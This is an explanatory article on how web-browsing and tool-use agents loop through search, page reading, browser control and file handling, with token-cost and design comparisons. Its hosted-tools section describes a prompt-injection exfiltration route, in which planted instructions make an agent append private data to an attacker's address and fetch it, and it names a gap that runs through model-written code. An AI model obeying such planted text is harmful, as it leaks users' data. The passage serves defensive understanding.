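# Web browsing and tool-use agents: how they search, read pages, operate a browser and handle files

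## How the action-observation loop works

A web agent, or tool-use agent, is a language model that runs in a loop and uses software tools such as a search engine, a page reader, a web browser, or a program that runs code or opens files. On its own, a language model only turns text (and, in many models, images) into more text, so it can't open a page or press a button. An ordinary program called the scaffold, or harness, runs the tools the model picks and passes the results back as new input. The model takes in each result and picks another tool until it has an answer or the scaffold stops it. People use agents to research questions across many sites, fill in forms, place orders and pull figures out of reports.

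Builders mostly agree about the loop, but they disagree about what a tool should return and whether an action should be a search query, a click on a numbered button, a mouse position or a short program. Much of the disagreement is about length, which is measured in tokens, fragments of text that the model reads or writes as one piece. According to estimates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, a token is about four characters of English, an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, and a research paper in PDF is about 125,000. The context window is the maximum a model can take in at once. Anthropic's recent models have a window of a million tokens, but much of the research on web agents used models with 128,000 or less.

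### One step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent, and web agents use the same loop. At each step, the scaffold first assembles the model's entire input: standing instructions, tool descriptions, the user's task, and the history of the run so far. The model keeps no memory between calls, so it can't use anything the scaffold leaves out.

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (Tongyi DeepResearch Team, 2025) includes the full instructions of a research agent built at Alibaba. They open with a paragraph on how to investigate a question, which tells the agent to put its final answer between two markers so that the scaffold can find it. Descriptions of five tools follow, for web search, page visits, Python code, academic search and file parsing. Each is a block of JSON, a plain-text format for names and values, that gives the tool's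 name, a sentence on its use, and its arguments. The visit tool, for example, requires a list of addresses and a "goal", the information the agent hopes to find there. Tool descriptions count as input, and Anthropic's set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens to every request, before any page content.

The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a piece of JSON naming one tool and filling in its arguments. The call has no effect until the scaffold reads the JSON and runs the tool. The scaffold then appends the call to the history, along with the tool's output, which is called the observation. If the tool fails, the error message usually serves as the observation, and the model can try something else. Then the scaffold sends the longer input back to the model.

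The loop ends when the model writes an answer with no tool call in it, or when it hits a limit. The Tongyi team allowed 128 tool calls per question. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office software, allowed 15 steps and counted anything longer as a failure.

### A short run

Suppose a user attaches attendance.xlsx, which lists the attendance at each of a football club's eight home matches, and asks how many of those matches had more than 90% of the seats filled. The club, stadium and figures are invented, but the call format follows Tongyi's tools.

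| Step | What the model writes | What the scaffold appends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `{"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": ["Northgate Stadium seating capacity"]}}` | Ten results with titles, addresses and excerpts. One excerpt gives 25,500 seats. The title of another mentions a rebuilt east stand. |
| 2 | `{"name": "visit", "arguments": {"url": ["address of result 2"], "goal": "current number of seats"}}` | "Since the rebuilding the stadium has 24,000 seats." |
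| 3 | `{"name": "parse_file", "arguments": {"files": ["attendance.xlsx"]}}` | The sheet as text: 18,240; 21,950; 23,100; 20,400; 22,300; 21,580; 23,870; 19,900. |
| 4 | Four matches, since 90% of 24,000 is 21,600. | Nothing. The run is over. |

If the model had relied on the excerpt in step 1, it would have set the threshold at 22,950 and answered "two". The loop would not have caught the error, because the scaffold only runs calls and appends results. The model has to judge whether a result is good enough.

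Real runs are messier, as *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows with a question from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The question asks how many cups of honey must be removed from a gallon before it weighs less than a gallon of mayonnaise, using densities from a particular set of chemistry materials on the LibreTexts site. The model searched, got densities from an unrelated site, searched again with the name of the materials, and visited a page. A separate summarising step turned the page into a short report, which gave densities of 1.420 grams per cubic centimetre for honey and 0.910 for mayonnaise. A few lines of Python gave 5.75, which rounds up to six cups. The densities happened to be correct, but the page was on a different publishing site from the one in the question, and the model's next message treated it as the specified source.

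### The loop in symbols

Enomoto and colleagues write the loop as a partially observable decision process. At step $t$ the website is in some state $s_t$, and the model, acting as a policy $\pi$, picks an action:

$$a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid I, o_t, \{(o_i, a_i)\}_{i=0}^{t-1})$$

$I$ stands for the instructions together with the task, $o_t$ is the current observation, and the set at the end is the history, each past observation paired with the action that followed it. The action moves the site to a new state, and the agent gets an observation of that state:

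$$s_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = \Omega(s_{t+1})$$

$P$ describes how the site responds. $\Omega$ turns the state into an observation the model can take in, and it always loses information. The observation might be a screenshot or ten search results, while the state also includes the part of the page below the screen, the server's database, and requests still in transit.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added another kind of action, in which the model can write a thought in ordinary language, such as a plan or a note on progress. A thought does nothing to the outside world and returns no observation, but it joins the context, where it can guide later steps. The history therefore holds thoughts as well as pairs of observations and actions.

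Partial observation can leave an agent unable to tell what its last action did. For example, an agent may fill in an order form, press Submit, and get an observation identical to the previous one. The server may have rejected the order, the order may have gone through but the confirmation has not loaded yet, or an invisible layer over the button may have caught the click. The agent should correct the form in the first case, wait in the second, and close the layer in the third. If it just presses Submit again, it may place the order twice. The model cannot work out which case it is in if $\Omega$ left out the detail that distinguishes them.

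The formula includes the history because not every observation shows the full state. Enomoto and colleagues ran nine model settings on 330 office tasks, first with only the current page and then with the previous four steps added. The success rate rose in all nine settings, by 0.3 to 10.9 percentage points. Agents with the history also tended to repeat the same action less often, which is consistent with the Submit example.

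### Where the loop came from

The loop took its present form in about eighteen months. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only browser through a fixed list of commands for searching, following links, finding phrases, scrolling, quoting passages and stopping. GPT-3 learned the commands by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations, and a second model, trained on human preferences between answers, picked the best of many attempts. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. ReAct needed no such training. Yao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM model a handful of worked examples to follow in its input, with three actions for searching and reading Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct scored 27.4%, against 29.4% for the same model reasoning without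 tools. On FEVER, a claim-checking test, it scored 60.9% against 56.3%. In a hand-checked sample of HotpotQA failures, invented facts or reasoning explained 56% of the errors without tools and none with them. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed ReAct's success on planning tasks to worked examples that closely resembled the test problem, not to mixing thoughts with actions. By then worked examples mattered less. In June 2023, OpenAI announced in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) that it had fine-tuned two models to recognise when a tool was needed and to return JSON matching a description the developer supplies. OpenAI also warned in that post that text returned by a tool can contain instructions, which the model may follow. The risk arises because observations and instructions reach the model in a single input.

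### What the history costs

WebGPT began every step with a fresh input that held the question, the visible part of the current page and a brief written summary of the state. ReAct instead kept all earlier thoughts, actions and observations in the input. The difference in the total text the model processes is small over a few steps, but it grows with the square of the number of steps.

Take an observation of 7,000 tokens. That is close to the average input of 6,720 tokens per step that Enomoto and colleagues measured when they gave the model the accessibility tree, a compact list of a page's elements that browsers keep for screen readers. If the scaffold keeps every observation, the first call carries one of them, the second carries two, and the fifteenth carries fifteen:

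$$7{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 15) = 7{,}000 \times \frac{15 \times 16}{2} = 840{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

If the agent keeps only the latest observation, the total is $7{,}000 \times 15 = 105{,}000$ tokens. Keeping every observation multiplies this total by $(n+1)/2$ for $n$ steps, which is eight here and about fifty for a run of a hundred steps. Both totals leave out the fixed part of the input. Anthropic's browser tools add 6,600 tokens to each step's input, or 99,000 over fifteen steps, nearly as many as the 105,000 for observations.

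The context window limits an agent more strictly than cost does. Tongyi's agent had 128 calls and a 128,000-token window, which leaves about 1,000 tokens per observation if nothing is dropped, and less once the model's own writing is counted. That is too little for reading whole web pages, so the Tongyi team's visit tool returns a summary. The team also built a mode that rebuilds the input at every step from the question, a running report that the model keeps up to date, and the last call with its result. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025), who runs a company that makes a browser agent, compared keeping the full history with keeping only the latest page and a compressed log of earlier steps. With the full history, the input passed 43,000 tokens after 15 actions. With the compressed log, it settled at about 12,600, but an order number that appeared at step 3 is missing at step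 9 unless the model wrote it down.

Prompt caching lowers the bill considerably. When a provider processes an input, it can store the intermediate computation and reuse it if the next request starts with exactly the same tokens. This suits an agent that only appends to its history, because each input is the previous one with a little added to the end. According to Bolin, with cache hits, the cost of running the model grows linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically.

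On Anthropic's models, caching a token for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price or less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million for cache reads, one-fortieth as much.

| Policy | Tokens the model takes in | Cost, in normally priced input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep every observation, no caching | 840,000 | 840,000 |
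| Keep every observation, cache reads at 10% | 840,000 | 204,750 |
| Keep every observation, cache reads at 5% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 840,000 | 168,000 |
| Keep every observation, cache reads at 2.5% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 840,000 | 149,625 |
| Keep only the latest observation | 105,000 | 105,000 |

The eight-to-one gap therefore shrinks to less than two to one, and to about 1.4 to one on the newest model. Price alone is now a much weaker reason to keep histories short.

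Caching doesn't free any space in the context window, though. The fifteenth input still holds 105,000 tokens of pages, most of them stale, and the model still has to find the relevant line among them. Caching also works only on an exact prefix. If the scaffold deletes the observation from step 3 when it reaches step 10, the provider charges in full for everything after that point, so trimming a little at every step can cost more than not trimming at all. Codex instead lets the history grow and replaces it with a shorter version once it passes a threshold. Bolin reports that an early version of Codex also caused cache misses by listing some of its tools in an inconsistent order.

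Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured how caching affects agents that answer research questions with a web search tool. Caching cut the cost by 41% to 80%, depending on the model, and the wait for the first token by 6% to 31%. Caching only the fixed instructions saved about as much as caching the whole conversation, and for GPT-4o, caching everything made the first token arrive 8.8% later than with no cache. The similar savings probably do not carry over to browser agents. The instructions in these tests ran to 10,000 tokens and, as Lumer and colleagues point out, the rest of the conversation was small in comparison. A browser agent that reads 7,000 tokens of page per step has more than 10,000 tokens of history after two steps.

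### What a page is

A web page exists in several forms at once. The server sends HTML, a text file in which nested tags mark headings, links, tables and input boxes. The browser turns this file into a tree of elements called the DOM (Document Object Model). Style rules set each element's size, colour, position and stacking order. Scripts, which are programs that arrive with the page, then change the tree, for example by adding prices fetched from the server, inserting a menu or replacing a button. The browser displays the current contents of the tree and updates the display whenever the tree changes.

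The page a person sees can therefore have little in common with the HTML that the server sent. Many sites send an almost empty file and let scripts build the rest, so a tool that downloads the file without running the scripts gets an almost empty page. Even the finished DOM tree is a poor match for the content a person sees. Vardanyan shows a single text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the accessibility tree, one for the heading and one for the box. By contrast, Google Sheets and Figma draw most of their interface as a picture on a canvas, so the DOM has no separate element for a cell or a shape.

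The model's actions also pass through the scaffold. In Enomoto and colleagues' set-up, every element on the page has a number, and the model writes something like `fill('12', 'hello')`. The scaffold then finds element 12 in the DOM and types "hello" into it. Grounding means turning an intended action into an operation on the right element or the right point on the screen. It can go wrong when a script changes the DOM tree between the observation and the click. In Vardanyan's example, a script replaces a Cancel button with a Delete button that has the same number.

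Builders have settled on four main designs, which differ in $\Omega$ and in the actions the model may take. The first gives the agent search and page-reading tools that return extracted text, without a browser. The second gives it the page's structure as a list of numbered elements and lets it click and type by number. The third sends the model screenshots and takes back mouse coordinates, because the agent should then be able to operate anything on a screen that a person can. The fourth avoids the page and has the model write code, work on files and call a site's programming interface directly.

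## The case for search and page-reading tools

The simplest of these designs gives the agent a search tool and a page reader but no browser. Supporters hold that this is enough for most questions, because answering them takes evidence and rarely requires clicking. For example, one GAIA question asks which writer Merriam-Webster quoted in its Word of the Day for June 27, 2022. The answer is a name on a public page, so an agent can find and read it without using the page's layout or buttons. *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes people doing research in a similar way, starting with a broad query, opening documents that look promising, skimming them for the passage they want, and searching again with what they have learned.

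Small models can do well with these tools. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent whose only tools are web search, a page reader, academic search and Python. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find, it scored 64.6%, against 67.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading commercial model of late 2025. On the text-only questions in GAIA, it scored 80.8%. Both tests suit the agent's design, though, because they ask for facts that it can find and read as text. The scores don't measure what share of real requests are like that.

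Li and colleagues add an argument based on about 97,000 recorded runs of their own agent. Failed runs averaged 71.7 tool calls and successful runs 38.4. Most of the difference came from searches (48.8 against 22.1), and failed runs opened only moderately more pages. They conclude that the agent struggled mainly with wording its queries and staying on course, rather than with moving around within documents. I expect the test setup partly explains that result, since the runs used a fixed collection of texts with nothing to click.

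### The search tool

The model writes one query or several at once, and the scaffold sends them to a search API, a paid service that returns a search engine's results as data. For each result the model gets a title, an address and a short excerpt. The search tool in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* takes a list of queries, runs them at the same time on Google and returns the top ten results for each. *RE-TRAC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns five results per query without filtering them.

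For the Merriam-Webster question, the OpenResearcher agent made this call:

`{"query": "Merriam-Webster Word of the Day June 27 2022", "topn": 10}`

The top result's excerpt included the word "jingoism", a definition and a line on its origin, but not the writer's name. The excerpt was enough for the agent to choose a page, which it then had to read. Some earlier systems let the model reason from the excerpts of one or a few results. Li and colleagues think this approach stops working on questions that take dozens of steps.

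A search tool can use a private collection of documents instead of the live web. For most of their work, Li and colleagues used a collection of 15 million documents. A small model turned each document into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The search tool turned each query into a vector too and returned the ten nearest documents. The agent saw titles, addresses and excerpts, as it would from Google.

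### Reading through a second model

Builders disagree more about the page reader. In one version, the agent says what it hopes to learn, and a second model reads the page on its behalf. The Tongyi agent's visit tool works this way, and its whole description is "Visit webpage(s) and return the summary of the content". A call for the dictionary page could look like this:

`{"name": "visit", "arguments": {"url": ["address of result 0"], "goal": "writer quoted in the entry for June 27, 2022"}}`

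The scaffold first fetches the page and extracts its text. The Tongyi and QUEST agents use Jina, an outside service, for this. Zhu and colleagues use Trafilatura, a program that keeps a page's main text, and they extract the text of PDF files page by page. The scaffold then passes the text and the goal to the second model, which is GPT-5-mini in QUEST and GPT-4o-mini in RE-TRAC.

Xie and colleagues print the instructions for this second model. It must find the parts of the page that bear on the goal and extract the relevant passages with their "full original context" as far as possible, even if they run past three paragraphs. It then writes a short summary, judges how much the page contributes to the goal, and returns a JSON object with three fields named "rational", "evidence" and "summary". Zhu and colleagues print almost the same instructions, including "rational", which is presumably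 a misspelling of "rationale", so the two tools seem to come from the same source.

For the dictionary page, the evidence field would hold the example sentence and its credit to Annie Levin of *The New York Observer*, and the summary would be that the entry quotes Levin. The rest of the page, including its menus and adverts, never enters the agent's context window.

The drawback is that the agent depends on the goal it sets and on a second model whose reading it can't check. If the goal had been "meaning of the word of the day", the second model could have left Levin out, and the agent would not have learned from the summary that the page named a writer. The agent can compare the summary with the passages in the evidence field, which helps a little, but the second model wrote out those passages too.

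The second model also adds a service that can fail. During part of QUEST's training, GPT-5-mini summarized pages and condensed the agent's history. Xie and colleagues say that request limits forced a substitute model to take over in about 3% of cases, and that training became unstable without the substitute. The page-reading tool also stored every page it fetched, along with the goal and the extract. The researchers turned about a million of these records into exercises that taught their own model to pick relevant passages out of cluttered pages.

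### Reading with open and find

Li and colleagues have the agent read the page itself. Their `open` tool takes either a link number from the current page or a full address, and optionally a starting line and a number of lines. It returns the text with numbered lines. The scaffold numbers each page it displays, so the model can return to an earlier page and cite the page and line that support a claim.

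In the Merriam-Webster run, the agent's next call was `{"cursor": 0, "id": 0}`, which means link 0 on page 0, the list of search results. The tool returned the whole entry, a little over twenty lines of text, including the quotation and Levin's name. The model then wrote "Scrolling", requested 200 lines of the same page from the top, and got the same text again. Later it opened the page once more to check the date, then answered correctly. The repeats did little harm because the page was short, but on a long page each would have added thousands of tokens to the history.

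For long pages the agent has the find tool, which searches the open document for an exact string. If the dictionary kept a whole year of entries on one page, the agent could call find with `{"pattern": "June 27, 2022"}` and go straight to the right entry. If the date appeared on the page as "27 June 2022", the call would find nothing, and the agent would have to guess another format or read on. Agents in the recorded runs called find only about three times each, compared with more than thirteen calls to open, but adding find still raised accuracy in a test by Li and colleagues.

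With open and find, the agent reads the page's own words, so no second model can leave out an important sentence. However, those words take up space in the agent's context window. The table compares the four tool sets.

| Agent | Search | Page reader | Other tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Several queries per call, ten results each | visit, with a goal | Python, Google Scholar, file parser |
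| QUEST (Xie and colleagues) | Several queries per call | visit, with a goal | Python, Google Scholar |
| RE-TRAC (Zhu and colleagues) | Usually one query per call, five results | visit, with a goal | None |
| OpenResearcher (Li and colleagues) | One query per call, ten results by default | open and find | None |

### Hosted tools

Developers no longer need to build any of this, because the companies that sell the models also run search and fetch tools. To use Anthropic's tools, a developer lists them in the request. Anthropic's servers then run the search or fetch the page and insert the result into the conversation. Developers can cap the number of searches, list sites to include or exclude, and give the user's approximate location to get local results.

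The fetch tool in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* takes an address and returns the page's full text with the time of retrieval. In its basic form, it accepts no goal and uses no second model. A developer can save tokens by setting a maximum length, but this is crude because the tool cuts the text off at that point. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, a developer's write-up of tests on the tool, reports that in one case with a 5,000-token limit, the text ended in the middle of a link in the site's navigation menu, before the tutorial on the page had begun.

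Since the February 2026 version of the page-reading tool, Claude can write and run a short program that filters a page before any of it reaches the context window. In newer versions, Claude also calls the search tool from inside a program by default, though developers can change this setting. The agent's own model decides what to keep, but it must write the filter before reading the page. According to Anthropic's *web search tool*, customers who reach Claude through a deployment hosted on Azure or managed by Google get only the basic search, without filtering.

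Anthropic also restricts which addresses Claude may fetch. An address must already have appeared in a user's message, the output of one of the developer's own tools, or an earlier search or fetch result. This rule guards against planted instructions that tell the agent to add private data from the conversation to the end of an address on the attacker's site and fetch that address, which would send the data to the attacker. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a newer Chinese edition of the fetch documentation, describes a remaining gap. If one of the developer's tools runs code that Claude wrote, Claude can make the code print an address, which then counts as tool output. Developers can now exclude such tools from the list of permitted sources. The fetch tool also refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or key, unless the credential appears in the developer's instructions or the user's own text.

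Google calls its counterpart "URL context". According to the documentation for Posit's *tool_web_fetch*, a function that works with both Google's and Anthropic's tools, only Anthropic's supports lists of permitted and blocked sites. In 2025, OpenAI's hosted search was closer to OpenResearcher, in that OpenAI's reasoning models could search, open a page and find text within it.

### Why names and formats matter

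A model may work well with only one of two page readers that do the same job under different names. Zhu and colleagues compared several companies' models on the same questions, adapting the tools' interfaces to each model but using the same program to fetch pages. For the Tongyi model, the search tool took a list of queries, the visit tool's argument was called "url" instead of "urls", and the output had separate sections for evidence and summary. For the GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu, the visit tool was called "open", took one address, used "pattern" as the name for the goal, and returned only a short summary.

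They did this to keep the comparison fair. A model learns to use tools from thousands of recorded runs in which the tool always has the same name, arguments and reply format, so writing calls in that form becomes a habit. If testers rename the arguments, some calls may fail for reasons unrelated to how well the model searches.

Such habits can also pass from one model to another. Xie and colleagues generated QUEST's training runs with the Tongyi model, and QUEST's definitions of search and visit match Tongyi's almost word for word. After training on these runs, QUEST became more likely to call tools that were not allowed in BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp that has a fixed collection of documents and allows only a single search tool. Among the tests with checkable answers, only BrowseComp-Plus had a lower score after that stage of training.

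Xie and colleagues also tried to reproduce the published scores of Qwen3.5, the model they built QUEST from. They used its official format for tool calls and its published strategy for managing long histories, but still got lower scores. They suspect undisclosed differences in prompts, tool descriptions or the handling of blocked sites. Both episodes are reasons to distrust a comparison in which every model gets one company's tools, although neither isolates the effect of names and formats.

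### What the design gains

Searching and reading cost very little. Serper, the search API that both Li and colleagues and Xie and colleagues use, charges $1 per thousand queries. The average run in OpenResearcher made about 34 searches, so searching would cost about three cents per question. Anthropic charges nothing for a fetch beyond the page's tokens. Costs matter more in training. Li and colleagues estimate that the 5.76 million searches behind their training data would have cost $5,760 at Serper's price and $28,800 from a competitor. Their estimate of zero for their own search engine leaves out the hardware. Preparing the index took eight hours on eight graphics processors, and serving it took four more.

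The tools also run well in parallel. A call to `visit` doesn't depend on which page the agent read last, so the scaffold can fetch ten pages at once. But actions in a browser session share a current page, perhaps with a half-finished form on it, so two simultaneous actions can interfere with each other.

A scaffold can store results and reuse them. Xie and colleagues keep one store for searches and one for pages. When the agent searches, the scaffold first looks for the identical query, then for a stored query with a very similar vector, and returns the stored results if it finds either. It runs a live search only if both lookups fail. It reuses a stored page only if the whole address matches. Matching similar queries saves money, but it could return the wrong results when a small difference matters, such as between a query about 2023 and one about 2024. Stored pages can also be out of date.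 Anthropic's fetch tool returns stored pages by default, and developers could not switch this off until a version released in March 2026.

Researchers value these tools most for making tests repeatable. Google's results change from week to week, so a rerun of the same test may fail because the web changed. With a frozen collection, the same query always returns the same documents. This works because the agent only searches and reads, so saved copies can replace live pages. The Tongyi team tested its training methods on a local copy of Wikipedia, which it compares to a wind tunnel, before moving to the live web.

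What a model learns from searching a frozen collection can carry over to live search. Li and colleagues trained a model only on runs in their frozen collection, then tested it with live search. It scored 26.3% on BrowseComp, up from 10.6% before training, and 64.1% on GAIA, up from 50.5%.

This worked only because the collection contained the answers. Before freezing it, Li and colleagues searched the live web for each training question together with its correct answer and added the roughly 10,000 documents they found. When they left these out and trained again, the score on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 54.8% to 6.4%. A frozen collection is therefore good for training and testing an agent, but it can't replace live search when nobody knows the answer yet.

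### What it can't reach

The most obvious gap in page-reading tools is pages that scripts fill in after the download. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that its fetch tool did not support such pages, and its newer documentation neither repeats nor withdraws the warning. In the developer's tests, a long programming tutorial came back as a title, a preview notice and a placeholder for a menu. The instructions, which the site shows in separate tabs for Python, Java and other languages, were missing. Claude noticed and said so, but an agent that didn't could wrongly conclude that the information doesn't exist. A later section covers how often fetches fail on live sites.

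A page-reading tool can handle pages that use scripts to produce their text by loading them in its own browser, letting the scripts finish, and then extracting the text. This is slower, but the agent still calls the same tool with the same arguments and doesn't have to operate the page itself. The tool will still miss text that appears only after someone picks a tab or scrolls, unless it is programmed to do so.

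Forms are harder for a page reader. A train timetable may show nothing until the visitor enters two stations and a date, and no search engine will have stored the result. Many sites put the contents of a form into the address of the results page, so an agent that has worked out the pattern can sometimes write the address for its own stations and date and visit it. Anthropic's rule against made-up addresses protects the user's data, but it also blocks this method, which is one of the few ways a page reader can get past a form.

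Search and fetch tools also can't read pages that require the user to log in, or do tasks that change something, such as booking a seat or cancelling an order. Supporters don't claim otherwise. They can answer that an agent should use a service's direct interface, rather than a web page, for questions about someone's own email or bank account, and should get a browser only for the jobs that need one. This is sensible as long as the agent can tell at the start which kind of job it has. An agent asked for the cheapest flight on a given day may run twenty searches through travel articles before it finds that it can only get the price by filling in a form.

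## The case for giving the agent the page's structure

An agent filling in a flight search form needs a way to specify which box to type in. For every button, link and box, the browser already stores a role ("button"), a name ("Search flights") and a state ("disabled"), because screen readers depend on them. Supporters of structure-based agents argue that the model should read these as text instead of working them out from an image. The agent tools in Playwright, Microsoft's library for controlling browsers, do this by default, using the accessibility tree, where the browser keeps this information. Playwright's documentation page *Snapshots* argues that text uses fewer tokens than images, that reading it takes no vision model, and that a reference to an element is exact while a mouse position is a guess.

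### Turning a page into a list

The "Total Weight (kg)" box from *Building Browser Agents* shows what the browser does for the model. In the HTML, the box is an `input` tag without a label of its own. One of its attributes points to a heading elsewhere in the markup. The heading holds the label and an asterisk, and the asterisk carries the invisible text "Required question". A model that reads the HTML has to follow these pointers through all 100-odd lines. The browser has already followed them, and its tree's entry for the box begins like this:

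`ref=39 textbox "Total Weight (kg) Required question"`

The rest of the entry gives a description and records that the box is required and has the cursor in it. To fill it in, the model writes `type({ref: 39, text: "72"})`.

According to *Region4Web* (2026), BrowserGym, a framework for running web agents, gets the accessibility tree from Chrome through the browser's debugging interface. It drops entries with no accessible content and prints each remaining entry on its own line, indented by depth, with its id, role, name and value.

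BrowserGym also drops containers that have no properties of their own, which can lose information. Kulikowski and More point out in *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's advice to web developers, that an agent can tell which product a Buy Now button belongs to because the button is inside that product's container. Without the containers, ten products and ten identical buttons become one flat list. Region4Web therefore keeps a container if at least two of its branches hold something visible.

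Other scaffolds send HTML with an id added to each element. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows the same wiki page in both forms. A link to the home page is `<a bid="7" href="/" visible="">` in the HTML, followed by its text, and `[7] link 'HomePage', clickable, visible` in the tree. The HTML keeps the link's address, and the tree gives the role as a plain word. These two lines are about equally long, but *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) reports that over a whole page the tree is about ten times shorter than the DOM. However, Enomoto and colleagues found that strong models with plenty of room to reason did better with HTML, a result that a later section examines.

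### Turning an id into an action

Playwright's introductory example is a to-do list. The agent opens the page and gets a tree with two entries, a heading and a text box with the id `e5`. It then calls `browser_type` with `e5` as the target, "Buy groceries" as the text and an instruction to submit. Playwright looks up which element `e5` stands for, checks that it is visible and enabled, types the text and submits it. The tool returns a new tree with a checkbox and the line "1 item left", which show the model that the action worked.

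According to Playwright's *Configuration*, an action has five seconds to succeed by default. Playwright then waits half a second for the action's effects to settle, so on a slow site the new tree may show the page before the result has arrived.

Ids go out of date when the page changes. If the model uses an old one, Playwright returns an error message that suggests taking a new snapshot. Vardanyan puts a version number in front of each id, so that `1:10` means element 10 in snapshot 1, and the scaffold rejects any call whose version isn't current. This prevents mix-ups such as a Delete button getting the id that a Cancel button had before. Region4Web's ids stay the same when the page changes, which also lets the scaffold match an element from one step to the next.

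Some scaffolds check an action before trying it. The agent in *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) explores several possible sequences of actions. It inspects the page's structure to see whether the target of each proposed action is visible and enabled. If not, it rejects the action and tells the model why, so that the model can propose a better one.

Roles and names also let programmers write safety rules. Vardanyan's scaffold can block clicks on anything whose label includes "refund" or "delete" unless the click is explicitly confirmed. A scaffold that receives only a mouse position would first have to work out which element is there. Dihan and colleagues treat a click on a button as possibly irreversible unless its label is a harmless one, such as "search" or "back". After the click, their scaffold checks the network traffic for requests that usually change data on the server.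 The first check relies on sites using the right markup. It treats links as safe, so it would miss a link that cancels a booking.

The tree covers the whole page, including the part below the screen, so the model can fill in many fields with one call. Vardanyan tested this with GPT-5.1 on a form with 28 fields. Grouping the actions cut the number of calls from 38 to 10, the time from 245 seconds to 105, and the tokens from 260,000 to 154,000. The model can't react to what happens between two grouped actions, so grouping suits fields that don't affect each other.

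### Pointing instead of tabbing

An agent that reads a tree made for screen readers can go straight to an element with a command such as `click('42')`, whereas a person using a screen reader often has to press Tab or the arrow keys to move through everything in between.

*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, CHI 2026) suggests how much an agent benefits from being able to point directly at things on the screen. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 60 everyday tasks on Windows, such as putting a frying pan in a shopping cart or making a chart in Excel. It completed 78.3% of them with mouse and keyboard but 41.7% with the keyboard alone, even though the researchers allowed it 100 steps instead of 50 in the keyboard-only runs. Those runs also took twice as long on average. About half of the actions in them were arrow-key presses, and the agent often lost track of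 which window would receive its keystrokes and went on typing into the wrong one.

The agent worked from images of the full screen in both conditions and never had to rely on the accessibility tree, so the result isn't evidence against using trees. It does show how badly the agent did when it could see a control but couldn't point to it. Keyboard navigation was workable, since eight blind and low-vision participants completed about 85% of the tasks without a mouse. With ids, the agent can avoid this kind of navigation.

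In a third condition, the agent could use the mouse again, but the screen was magnified to 150%, which left part of the desktop out of view. Its success rate fell to 28.3%.

### Shrinking the page

Accessibility trees are still long, often tens of thousands of tokens according to Kerboua and colleagues. The HTML for pages in WorkArena, a set of office tasks on the ServiceNow platform, takes 40,000 to 500,000 tokens. Most builders therefore remove parts of the page before the model sees it, which researchers call observation reduction.

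The crudest method is to cut by position. The scaffold can send only the elements in the viewport, the part of the page that fits on the screen, and let the agent scroll for more. This requires no judgement about content, and trees like the one in TimeWarp already mark visible elements. However, the agent uses a step for every scroll and can no longer see a long form and its error messages together. Other scaffolds send the page from the top and stop at a token limit, which can cut off a form's submit button because it is usually at the bottom.

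Rules can remove redundant text. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a short program deletes a text entry if its parent entry's name already contains the same words. For example, a button named "Add to cart" often has a child entry with the text "Add to cart", which the program deletes. It keeps the text under headings, paragraphs and similar entries, where the child holds the actual prose. The program uses no tokens because it doesn't call a model.

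Playwright's developers have also tried rules. In October 2025, they added snapshots that replaced each unchanged branch of the tree with a single line, according to NewReleases' *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.43*. The current settings offer only full snapshots or none.

Retrieval by relevance treats the page as a small collection of documents. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara et al., 2026) tests a version in which the scaffold writes a short text for each HTML element with its tag, wording and main attributes. A ranking method scores every element against a query made up of the task and the agent's previous actions. The method may be BM25, which counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, or a comparison of vectors like the one OpenResearcher uses for documents. The scaffold keeps the top 10 to 200 elements and adds their neighbours in the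 tree so that the fragments make sense.

The weakness is that the next element an agent needs may have nothing to do with the wording of the task. An agent ordering a laptop, for example, may need a button labelled "Next". Enomoto and colleagues traced one failure to this cause. In tests by Kerboua and colleagues on WorkArena, an agent that pruned with BM25 matched the 53.6% success rate of an agent with unpruned trees only when it kept about two-thirds of the text. When it kept 44%, its success rate fell to 45.8%.

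FocusAgent, built by Kerboua and colleagues, uses a small model to choose which lines of the tree the agent sees. The scaffold numbers the lines and sends them to the small model with the task. The small model, instructed to keep any line it is unsure about, reasons about the page and returns the ranges of line numbers to keep. The scaffold deletes the other lines and notes how many are missing. This removed 61% of the text, and the agent's success rate ranged from 43.9% to 53.2% depending on the small model used.

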